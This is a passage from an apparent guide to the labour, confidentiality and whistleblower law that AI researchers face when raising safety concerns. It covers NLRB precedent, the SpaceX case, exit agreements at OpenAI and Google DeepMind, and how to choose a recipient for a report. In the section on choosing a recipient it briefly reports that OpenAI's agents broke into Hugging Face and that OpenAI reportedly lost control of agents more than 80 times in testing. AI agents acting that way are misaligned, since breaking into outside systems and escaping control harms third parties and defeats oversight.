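If the general counsel prosecutes, the government pays for the case. The Board applies the "motivating factor" standard, under which the researcher who missed two deadlines would lose.

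A worker who wins can get her job back, along with lost pay and benefits, but the employer pays no fines or punitive damages. The Board subtracts what she earned elsewhere in the meantime, so a researcher whom a competitor hires within a month may receive very little. In *Thryv, Inc.* (2022), the Board added compensation for other financial losses, and Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB* gives medical bills and moving costs as examples. Appeals courts disagree on whether the Board can award this compensation.

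President Trump removed a member of the Board in early 2025, which left it without enough members to decide cases for about a year. It regained a quorum on 7 January 2026. Since August it has had three Republican members and one Democrat. By custom the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes, so the Republicans can now do so without the Democrat's vote. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, general counsel Carey (2026) listed the precedents she wants the Board to reconsider. She has told regional offices to keep applying existing law until it does.

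| Subject | Rule in early December 2026 | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| When one worker's act is concerted | *Miller Plastic*: all the circumstances count | Carey wants the Board to reconsider it |
| Support for contractors and interns | *American Federation for Children*: protected | Not on Carey's August list |
| Abusive conduct during protected activity | *General Motors* (2020): the employer may punish it as it would at any other time | The Board confirmed this rule in September 2026 |
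| Compensation for wider financial losses | *Thryv*: available | Carey wants the Board to reverse it |
| Appeals to outsiders, and disloyalty | *Eastex* and *Jefferson Standard* | The Board cannot overrule the Supreme Court |

Carey's list also includes *McLaren Macomb*, a decision on severance agreements.

The September ruling, the new majority's first major decision, applies to conduct online as well as at work, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB Goes On A Lion Hunt*. A researcher who insults an executive in a staff chat about working conditions can therefore lose her job if the company would have dismissed anyone else for the same words. The National Law Review's *NLRB Reinstates Wright Line Framework for Employee Misconduct During Protected Activity* advises employers that they may enforce ordinary standards of civility, so AI staff have reason to keep their letters polite.

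### The SpaceX open letter

In June 2022, SpaceX engineers circulated an open letter inside the company. They called chief executive Elon Musk's behaviour on Twitter an embarrassment and asked the company to condemn it and to enforce its rules on harassment consistently. SpaceX fired eight employees over the letter. In January 2024, the Labor Board's general counsel issued a complaint accusing SpaceX of firing them illegally.

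SpaceX sued the Board, arguing that its structure was unconstitutional because the president could not freely remove its members and judges. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, agreed that the structure was likely unconstitutional and kept the Board's case against SpaceX on hold. The National Law Review's *NLRB Relinquishes Jurisdiction Over SpaceX, Abandoning Yearslong Legal Battle* (2026) notes that similar challenges continue in other courts.

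The case ended on a different argument, SpaceX's claim that it belonged with railways and airlines, which come under the Railway Labor Act and a separate agency, the National Mediation Board. The Labor Board's previous general counsel had rejected this claim, but after Trump fired her, her acting successor asked the mediation board for its view. The engineers pointed out that Congress had never given that agency power over commercial space travel, and that SpaceX, unlike an airline, carries only "hand-picked customers". The mediation board sided with SpaceX on 14 January 2026. It reasoned that a rocket travels through the air on its way to space, and that anyone can email the company through its website to ask about buying a trip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). The Labor Board dismissed the case on 9 February.

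The engineers therefore never got a decision on whether Section 7 protected their letter. They had a good argument that it did, because they were complaining partly about how their employer dealt with harassment. Four years after the firings, their remaining claims are under California law, in a suit some of them brought against SpaceX and Musk for harassment and retaliation. In November 2026 SpaceX lost an attempt to move that suit into private arbitration (Santiago, 2026, *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*).

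The outcome matters for AI because SpaceX has since acquired the AI company xAI (Fox Business, *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*). The Railway Labor Act has no equivalent of Section 7's broad protection for non-union workers. AI researchers at SpaceX could argue that training a language model has nothing to do with transport, especially if a separate subsidiary employs them. But the Labor Board has signalled that it will avoid further cases against the company, so these researchers should assume they have no Section 7 protection in practice.

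### Signing "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. They warned that AI could become too capable for people to understand or control. Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signers.

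Signing was clearly concerted activity, and *Eastex* lets workers appeal to the government. The signers criticised no particular company's product, so a charge of disloyalty would be weak. But they were asking for protection from a danger to everyone, and that request by itself probably falls outside "mutual aid or protection". They could argue that automated AI development means machines doing their work, so their concern is about job security, as it was for Kaiser's engineers, who worried about immigration rules. This argument is reasonable but would be easier to make if the signers had mentioned their jobs.

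Researchers in California may have better protection under state law. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal. California courts have read "political" to include support for a cause, and a request for government action on AI seems to qualify. These sections have no exception for supervisors, so they could help a research lead whom federal labour law excludes.

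In practice, an Anthropic employee had little to fear from signing a letter that her chief executive had also signed. The legal position would matter more to someone whose employer opposed the letter.

### Refusing a task together

Suppose six researchers refuse to prepare a model for release because they think its safeguards are inadequate, but keep doing their other work.

Workers can stop work together without a union and without warning. The best-known example, included in Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity*, is *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum Co.* (1962). The company fired workers who had walked out of a machine shop because it lacked adequate heating. The Supreme Court upheld the Labor Board's decision to protect them, even though they had made no specific demand before leaving.

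Unlike the machinists, the six researchers are protesting about danger to the public, which may not count as mutual aid, and are refusing one task while drawing full pay. The Labor Board calls such a refusal a partial strike and does not protect it, because the workers are setting their own terms for the job. In *Audubon Health Care Center* (1983), the Board let a nursing home discipline staff who refused to cover an extra group of patients but kept working elsewhere.

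Researchers would be safer if they stopped work altogether and made clear they were protesting something such as impossible deadlines. The company could not fire them for striking, but it could hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for a vacancy before returning. A researcher in New York may do better under the state's whistleblower law, which lets her refuse to take part in an activity that poses a specific danger to the public while she continues her other work.

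### Joining a cross-company staff group

In September 2026 Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group seeks stronger safeguards and wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Mishkin encouraged people who stay in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

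Of the four acts, joining such a group is the most likely to be protected, because the Act covers early conversations between workers who may later do something together. Under *Eastex*, it doesn't matter that the members work for competing companies. Protection still depends on the group's purposes. If members work out how to protect each other from retaliation, or how to get more time for testing, they are discussing working conditions. If they only plan a campaign for a worldwide pause, they face the same doubt about protection as the signers of "Pacing the Frontier".

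Meeting across companies creates two practical risks. Section 7 gives nobody a right to show confidential test results or model designs to a competitor's staff, even for a good cause. Some members may also be supervisors, who could lose their jobs for taking part, and a court might treat what they know about the group as known to the company. The Irish Times reports that AI staff have been discussing their concerns in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and at private dinners. Office channels are the worst choice because the employer can read them and, under the Board's *Caesars Entertainment* decision (2019), can usually ban organising on its own systems if it treats other non-work messages the same way.

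### Resigning alone in public

That same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on social media that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A colleague said he had taken "the group chat public".

If others in the chat shared his concerns, Coxon could argue that he was voicing a group complaint. But the *Meyers* rule covers bringing such complaints to management, and the danger he described was again mainly to the public. More basically, Section 7 protects workers from retaliation by their employer, and he had already left, so it would not restore his job or salary. It might become relevant if a company later punished him in some other way, such as by trying to take back equity.

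People who speak out alone and stay in their jobs have more to lose. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind each went public with their own fears about AI. In the US, Section 7 would give an employee in that position little protection if her employer objected, unless she was speaking for colleagues and about their work. She would be safer if she and even one colleague raised the same concern in a joint letter and explained how it affected their jobs.

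### Unions at AI companies

A union contract could solve some of these problems. If it gave staff the right to refuse work on models that had not passed agreed tests, a researcher who used that right alone would have the same protection as the driver in *City Disposal*. Most union contracts also require a good reason for dismissal, which replaces at-will employment. But a company has to bargain only over pay and working conditions, so it could decline to discuss a clause about model releases. Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021 without seeking a company-wide election, so Google has no duty to bargain with the union as the representative of its AI researchers.

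The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to the company's military ties and to Google's decision to drop its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. From their first day at work, British law protects employees from dismissal for joining a union or taking part in its activities. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, staff can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to order recognition. The order would normally cover only pay, hours and holidays. A lawful strike must be mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work, so a strike aimed purely at a military contract would probably not be lawful.

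## What confidentiality, non-disparagement and pay-secrecy rules can forbid

Nearly all AI researchers have individual contracts that limit what they can say. Companies usually ask staff to sign these when they join, and some ask for further promises when they leave. These agreements can contain four kinds of restriction.

| Term | What it restricts | What an employer can usually enforce | What it usually cannot enforce |
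|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Sharing confidential information | A ban on giving trade secrets to competitors, the press or the public | A ban on reporting suspected violations to the authorities |
| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, even when it rests on public facts | A promise not to criticise lawful conduct, though US labour law limits this for most staff | A ban on protected disclosures |
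| Equity condition | Keeping or selling shares after speaking out or refusing to sign | Loss of shares that have not yet vested when someone leaves | Loss of equity as a punishment for a protected disclosure |
| Pay secrecy | Discussing wages, bonuses or equity | A duty on payroll staff to keep other people's records private | A ban on ordinary US employees discussing their own pay |

The law is least settled for statements that no whistleblower statute protects, such as a former employee's blog post about a dangerous but lawful model release.

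### What an NDA cannot stop

An employer can generally enforce an NDA against a researcher who publishes a training method or passes test logs to a competitor, but it has much less power to restrict reports to the government.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to enforce, or even threaten to enforce, an NDA against someone who reports possible securities violations to the SEC. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of an agreement alone. The first such case, in 2015, involved the engineering company KBR, which had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the warning, but KBR still paid $130,000 and changed it. In September 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that made no exception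 for reports to the SEC. That month the SEC also fined Monolith Resources, an unlisted energy technology company, for making departing staff give up whistleblower awards, so the rule applies to unlisted AI companies too. However, it covers only securities violations, and workers cannot sue under it themselves.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) makes a researcher immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of any law.

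If she later sues for retaliation, she can also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court, provided she files it under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in any confidentiality agreement they have signed or updated with a worker or contractor since May 2016. An employer that leaves it out can still enforce the agreement, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person in a federal trade-secret case.

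The immunity does not excuse a worker for breaking into files she had no right to open. It also covers only trade-secret law, so a company could still sue her for breach of contract, and she would have to argue that enforcing the contract would be against public policy. Even a disclosure to a lawyer can lead to a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim at the outset because he had not yet shown that he met the conditions for immunity.

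In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code also bars employers from adopting any rule that prevents employees from reporting violations. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers. An NDA therefore cannot lawfully stop a covered employee from warning the state's attorney general about such a danger, even if no law has been broken, but it could stop her from publishing confidential test results.

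### Limits on non-disparagement clauses

A non-disparagement clause can restrict a researcher who has no secrets to reveal. It might forbid her to say that a model is unsafe even if the evidence is in the company's own public safety report.

The most important federal limit for ordinary employees is *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Labor Board decision about a Michigan hospital that had laid off 11 employees and offered them severance agreements. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *NLRB Rules Severance Agreements with Confidentiality Provisions Violate Employee NLRA Rights*, one clause banned discussion of the agreement and another banned statements that could harm the hospital, with no time limit. The Board held that the hospital broke the law by offering the agreement, whether or not anyone signed it. The clauses were broad enough to stop people from discussing working conditions or helping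 the Board with an investigation.

The decision helps researchers indirectly. Section 7 may not cover a warning about danger to the public, but it does cover complaints about hours and staffing, which a ban on all criticism would also forbid. A company therefore has to narrow such a clause to make it lawful. The decision gives little help to statutory supervisors.

*McLaren Macomb* may not last much longer. In February 2025 the Labor Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance on enforcing it, including guidance on agreements workers had already signed, but the decision remained binding, as the law firm Perkins Coie (2026) explains. In April 2026 the Board applied it again, to a telecoms retailer that had drafted its non-disparagement clause to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). Franczek's *NLRB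 Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* adds that the Board did not reconsider the rule because it lacked the customary three votes.

National Labor Relations Board general counsel Crystal Carey has asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a pending case called *Valley Radiology*, according to the National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb and Other Biden-Era Labor*. *NY Severance Rules Persist Despite McLaren Macomb Threat* (Berman, 2026) noted that lawyers were still only speculating about a reversal in mid-October 2026. Anyone offered a severance agreement should check whether the Board has decided *Valley Radiology*.

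California's limits would still apply after a reversal. Under the Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, a separation agreement cannot stop an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful. An agreement with a non-disparagement clause must state this right. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer, and give her at least five business days to do so.

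The Act has two gaps that matter for AI. It covers only unlawful acts, so a company can still pay a departing researcher not to criticise a lawful AI release, unless federal labour law makes the clause too broad. It also does not apply to a negotiated settlement of a claim the researcher has already filed. A separate California law stops settlements from hiding the facts of harassment or discrimination claims, but it does not cover disputes about AI safety. A researcher who sues over retaliation and settles may therefore face stricter confidentiality terms than a colleague who resigns.

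Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to punish current employees for disclosing information about working conditions, as long as they reveal no trade secrets. An employee who says "Managers gave us four days to test this model" is describing a working condition, though the company might argue that its test schedule is confidential.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years working on governance and forecasting. The company asked him to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause. He refused, although he expected this to cost him vested equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI. His refusal kept him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound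 him.

OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticizing the company for life and forbade them even to admit that the agreement existed, according to Kelsey Piper of Vox, whom the blogger Simon Willison quotes. People who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. AIWI reports that OpenAI had used such terms since 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Because signers could not mention the agreement, departing employees had no easy way to learn what others had done or whether anyone had negotiated better terms.

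Kokotajlo revealed his refusal in an online comment on 11 May 2024, and Piper published her investigation on 17 May. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it never had. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the equity terms, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them.

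OpenAI staff took the matter to the SEC in July 2024. Wilson and colleagues describe the complaint as one about misled investors, but AIWI and the National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), an article by whistleblower advocates, describe it as a challenge to the contracts. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

- made no exception in their non-disparagement clauses for reports to the SEC
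- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities
- required staff to keep the agreements themselves secret
- made staff give up financial awards for whistleblowing

If the agreements did contain these terms, they closely resembled agreements the SEC had penalised elsewhere. According to AIWI, no result has become public. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential and need not announce that it has closed one, so the lack of a public result is little evidence about the merits of the complaint. Five senators also wrote to Altman that month. OpenAI now confirms in its published policy on raising concerns that staff can report to government agencies.

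OpenAI changed its terms a week after Kokotajlo's comment, without a court ruling and before the SEC complaint. That suggests publicity was more effective than the law. It also means the change depends on a company promise. As Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's decision did not change the law, so any other AI company could propose similar terms.

### When a company can take back equity

Equity usually vests in stages over several years. Someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part, and courts usually accept this. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court upheld a plan under which an employee who resigned forfeited his unvested shares, because he had agreed to earn them by staying.

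A company has a weaker case for taking back vested equity, because the employee has already done the work. The strength of its case depends heavily on the plan's wording and on whether the equity is a share, an option or some other right. No court ruled on OpenAI's terms. But a company that cancelled someone's equity because she had made a protected disclosure would be retaliating against her, even if the plan allowed it.

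An unlisted company can also put pressure on a critic without cancelling her equity, by excluding her from share sales. Staff can often sell only when the company arranges a sale, so exclusion could leave her with shares worth millions on paper that she cannot sell. This threat is weaker at a listed company such as Anthropic, where staff can sell vested shares on the stock exchange once any lock-up period has ended.

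Anthropic also had non-disparagement clauses in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, after people discussed these clauses, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said it would not enforce existing clauses and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

OpenAI presented its clause to departing employees. Many Google DeepMind staff in London accepted theirs as a condition of getting the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

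In 2024 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, signed a confidentiality agreement containing such a clause. He says he raised the clause with the company in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work. On 21 October he published the clause, saying it "forbids any criticism forever" and makes no exception for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

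That day the BBC also published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had just resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, and stopped working the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April. She knowingly broke the clause by speaking to the BBC. She had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that being sued by Google was a different kind of risk.

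After her interview, some current staff in Britain checked their contracts and found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October an executive told them Google would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said the company had recently removed the "post-termination aspect" from its terms for new hires.

| Group | Position after 3 November 2026 |
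|---|---|
| New hires | The clause ends when they leave, but Google did not say it had removed the ban on criticism during employment |
| Current staff | Existing contracts unchanged |
| Former staff | Contracts unchanged, but an executive has said that Google will not enforce the clause |

Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts. Current employees want the clause removed from those as well, NDTV reports, citing the Washington Post. Their request is reasonable, because an executive's internal statement is less secure than a change to the contract. English law can hold a company to a promise not to enforce its rights if someone has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. But the company may be able to withdraw the promise for the future by giving reasonable notice. A former employee who plans to speak publicly therefore has good reason to keep a copy of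 the statement.

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act, which also applies to settlements, makes the clause void only so far as it would prevent a protected disclosure, so the clause could not have stopped Kirsch from making one to Google in September. Whether it could restrict a press interview depends on what the person says. An account of facts showing that a model endangers people might be protected if it met the strict conditions for going to the press. The Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* quotes Liguori as saying she felt "ashamed to work at Google". That is an opinion and would probably not be protected by itself. To enforce the clause against such a remark, Google would have to persuade a court that a lifetime ban on opinions was reasonable, and no court has ruled on that.

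Google told the BBC that it had dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation, but the clause still worried staff. The AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, scores companies on whether they state clearly that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition, as AIWI reports it, Google and OpenAI got seven out of ten, Anthropic got ten, and Meta and xAI got zero. Nine months later Kirsch published a clause that, by his account, had no such exception, so workers can't rely on a good public policy without also reading their contracts.

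### The right to discuss pay

In the US, Section 7 lets employees discuss salary, bonuses and benefits with colleagues, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026), and equity is usually part of the same pay package. An employer cannot take away this right by calling the information confidential. But human resources staff who see other people's pay records at work have no general right to share them.

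Statutory supervisors lack this federal right, but section 232 of California's Labor Code bars employers from punishing any employee for disclosing their own wages. In Britain, section 77 of the Equality Act 2010 makes a pay-secrecy clause unenforceable against someone trying to find out whether pay differences are linked to sex, race or another protected characteristic. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026, bans contract terms that stop workers from disclosing their pay. It also lets workers ask for average pay levels for comparable work, broken down by sex.

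Pay secrecy has remained common despite these rights. In a 2010 survey by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, 62 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men in the US private sector said their employer banned or discouraged discussion of pay. In *On the Books, Off the Record*, Sun, Rosenfeld and Denice (2021) analysed a 2017–2018 survey in which nearly half of full-time workers reported a ban or discouragement. Both surveys rely on workers' reports, so some of the rules may have been unwritten customs. They also cover the whole economy and may not describe AI companies.

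People also keep quiet even when no rule requires it. In *The Salary Taboo*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia studied about 750 employees at a large Asian bank and found that many were unwilling to reveal their salaries to colleagues or ask what colleagues earned. They were more willing to share information about seniority. Removing a pay-secrecy rule may therefore have little effect.

### How secrecy could reduce safety reporting

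The possible loss of equity can deter a researcher from speaking out even if the company never sues and would probably fail to take the equity. Suppose she holds $2 million in vested equity and her lawyer puts the chance of losing it at 5 per cent. Her expected loss from speaking out is $100,000, plus legal fees.

The best evidence that unenforceable terms change behaviour comes from a different kind of clause, the non-compete, which forbids people to join a competitor. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) compares survey responses from about 11,500 US workers in states whose courts enforce non-competes and states whose courts do not. In both groups of states, workers with non-competes were less likely to change jobs and more likely to avoid competitors when they did. They received job offers at similar rates to other workers, but often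 gave the clause as a reason for rejecting a competitor's offer, even where no court would have enforced it. These decisions were closely related to whether they believed the employer would sue.

The study compares people who signed with people who didn't, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. But those differences don't easily explain why workers cited a void clause when they turned down a job. AI researchers could plausibly react the same way, and many of them work in California, where non-competes have long been void. A DeepMind employee told the Washington Post that if Google could not enforce the lifetime clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

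Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, tested more directly whether contracts suppress criticism. California, Illinois and New Jersey had passed laws to stop employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. The researchers compared Glassdoor reviews of employers before and after the laws, using other states as a control. Reviews became more negative where the laws applied, and more of them mentioned harassment, which suggests that the broader NDAs had kept some workers quiet. The finding may not fully carry over to AI safety concerns, because an anonymous review is much less risky than a signed report to a regulator, and a worker can describe harassment without revealing technical secrets.

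Money also seems to affect formal complaints about safety. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees complained more about workplace safety when state unemployment benefits rose. Higher benefits reduce the cost of being fired. For an AI researcher, though, even generous unemployment pay would be tiny compared with a large equity stake.

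Secrecy can also hide the terms themselves. Departing OpenAI employees could not compare their agreements, and the DeepMind staff who found the lifetime clause noticed it only after a former colleague mentioned hers on the news. People can't easily object to a term together if they don't know that others have it too. Rules on private arbitration add to the problem. The National Law Review's *NLRB Upholds Confidentiality Provision in Arbitration Agreement in Part* reports that in *Ralphs Grocery* (August 2026), the Labor Board let an employer keep the content and outcome of arbitrations secret, although the employer could not stop employees from revealing that an arbitration had taken place. If a researcher proves in arbitration that her company punished her for a safety report, her colleagues may therefore hear about the case without learning that she won.

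Pay secrecy might reduce safety reporting in a similar way. If a company cuts a researcher's equity grant after she writes a critical memo, and she has never discussed equity with her colleagues, she doesn't know whether it cut their grants too. She may therefore miss evidence of retaliation. Staff who learn not to discuss pay may also become reluctant to discuss other sensitive matters. Both effects are plausible, but no published study appears to have tested whether pay secrecy reduces safety reporting.

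A study could test this by comparing safety reports before and after companies adopted open pay scales, using similar companies that kept pay secret as a control. It would have to separate the effect of pay secrecy from the effect of generally secretive management, which might discourage workers from talking about both pay and safety.

### The case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A competitor that obtained a training method could save years of work. Publishing an unpatched weakness could help someone steal model weights. Companies also need to share sensitive results internally. If managers could not trust staff to keep secrets, they would probably share safety test results with fewer people who could notice a problem.

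Non-disparagement clauses are harder to defend, but they have some use. A company and a former employee may both want to end a dispute, and she may accept money in return for not reopening it. Without such a clause, the company might offer less. This argument is strongest when both sides make the same promise, the employee has had legal advice, and she could refuse without losing anything she had already earned. OpenAI's old terms did not meet the last condition, because they put vested equity at risk.

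There is also some evidence for keeping pay private. Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random selection of University of California employees about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Those paid less than the median for their department and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while better-paid staff were no more satisfied. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, found that US state laws protecting discussion of pay lowered average wages by about 2 per cent. They argue that an employer bargains harder with each worker when a rise for one would lead others to ask for the same. Neither study looked at whether people reported dangers.

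The need to protect secrets justifies an NDA that covers model weights, training methods and unpatched weaknesses, but not a lifetime ban on criticising a company on the basis of public facts, because such criticism gives competitors no new information. A company can protect its secrets and still state in the contract that staff may report violations and dangers to the authorities, take legal advice and discuss their working conditions. Adding those exceptions to every existing agreement would take little effort, and staff would then not have to rely on an executive's promise or a lawyer's opinion that a restriction is void.

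## Raising a concern: the steps, the recipients and the deadlines

A researcher with a concern should first write it down, identify a law that covers it and see a lawyer. She can then choose a recipient, decide what to disclose and organize her records before she reports. The order matters because some early mistakes can't be undone. If she gives a journalist confidential test results on Monday and goes to the attorney general on Tuesday, the company can still fire her for giving the results to the journalist. In an emergency, such as a release planned for the next morning, she may have to complete all these steps in a few hours.

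### Writing down the concern and matching it to a law

A one-page note should separate what she knows from what she believes. In the unguarded-weights case, she might know that 640 accounts can copy the weights and that copying leaves no entry in the log. She might believe that this breaks the security commitments in the company's published framework. The facts help show that her belief is reasonable. People often write only the conclusion, such as "security here is a disaster", which gives an investigator nothing to check. Presenting a guess as a fact is also risky, because the company can use one error to discredit the rest.

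Next she needs to work out whether she is reporting a violation, a danger or both. Even if the danger worries her more, she should look for a violation, because more laws protect reports of violations. In California she can start with the company's own framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow theirs. She should not assume that the law protects every serious safety warning. If the problem also affects her colleagues' work, Section 7 could protect her if she raises it jointly with them.

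### Taking independent legal advice

The company's lawyers represent the company, so she needs an employment lawyer of her own, preferably one who has handled whistleblower cases. She should contact the lawyer from a personal device and account. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co.* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not privileged because she sent them from a work account she knew the company could monitor.

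A worker can usually explain the problem at a first meeting with a lawyer without revealing trade secrets. The federal immunity for giving trade secrets to a lawyer applies only when she suspects a violation of law, so she should be especially careful if the danger breaks no law. The most common mistake is to wait until after a dismissal to see a lawyer, because by then she may already have copied files or signed a severance agreement.

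### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | Legal protection | Likely effect | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Under most of the laws, but not Dodd-Frank unless she has also told the SEC | Can fix the problem quickly, but may be under pressure to release | High, because the manager knows who reported |
| Board | Usually, if directors have authority over her or can investigate | Can overrule executives, but relies on them for information | Lower through an anonymous channel, unless few people knew the facts |
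| Regulator | The strongest, if the law covers reports to that agency | Can demand documents and seek penalties, often slowly | Fairly low if the agency keeps her name confidential |
| Legislator | Good under Sarbanes-Oxley, the federal contractor law and New York law; less certain in California outside a formal inquiry | Can question a company publicly; committees can issue subpoenas | Moderate, because the office may publish what it learns |
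| Outside safety organisation | Little, unless the company has authorised staff to report there | Can judge technical evidence but cannot order changes | High if the company investigates staff contacts |
| Journalist | None under the US whistleblower laws; conditional in the EU and Britain | Can create pressure within days | High if the story contains details that few people knew |

Internal reports are the easiest to make, but recent cases at OpenAI suggest that they often aren't enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time, according to a letter from House Democrats described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of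 cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who recall staff taking security concerns to senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, so the complaints may not have been the reason. These cases are not a representative sample, because newspapers rarely report problems that managers fix quietly.

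A regulator has more power. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. If that is accurate, an employee could greatly help the office by telling it which records exist.

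Individual legislators can ask questions but cannot force a company to answer. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents in the summer of 2026. He then wrote again to complain that they had not provided what he asked for, according to his office. Constantin reports that OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the two employees' warnings. After Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

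A Californian who suspects a violation is usually best off reporting it in writing to both her manager and the state attorney general. If the company may have misled investors, she should consider writing to the SEC before she tells anyone at work, so that Dodd-Frank protects her from the start. A phone call to the SEC does not secure that protection. The common mistake is to tell the most sympathetic listener, such as a friend on another team, without checking whether the law protects a report to that person.

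### Limiting what is disclosed and keeping lawful records

A report should contain enough for the recipient to find the problem and little else. The researcher who discovers the unguarded weights can tell the attorney general how many accounts have access and which logs would confirm it. She should leave out instructions for copying the weights and ask how to send any sensitive evidence securely.

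Removing files is the most damaging common mistake. It gives the company a reason to fire or sue a worker, and it can weaken her claim even if the company discovers it only after firing her illegally. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that an employee who had copied confidential documents could still sue, but that such misconduct can generally rule out reinstatement and limit back pay.

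A researcher can normally keep her own contract, equity papers and performance reviews. She can also keep a private diary of who said what and when, leaving out technical secrets. It is safer to note where the company's evidence is stored than to take it, and an agency or court can then order the company to produce it. She should not secretly record meetings in California, where recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent. Once she expects a legal dispute, she should turn off disappearing messages and delete nothing relevant, because a court can penalise her for destroying evidence.

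### Reporting and watching for retaliation

A worker should put her report in writing, date it, and state which law or danger it concerns. If she raises the matter only in conversation, the company can later deny that it knew. An anonymous report protects her identity but allows the same denial, so she should keep proof that she sent it.

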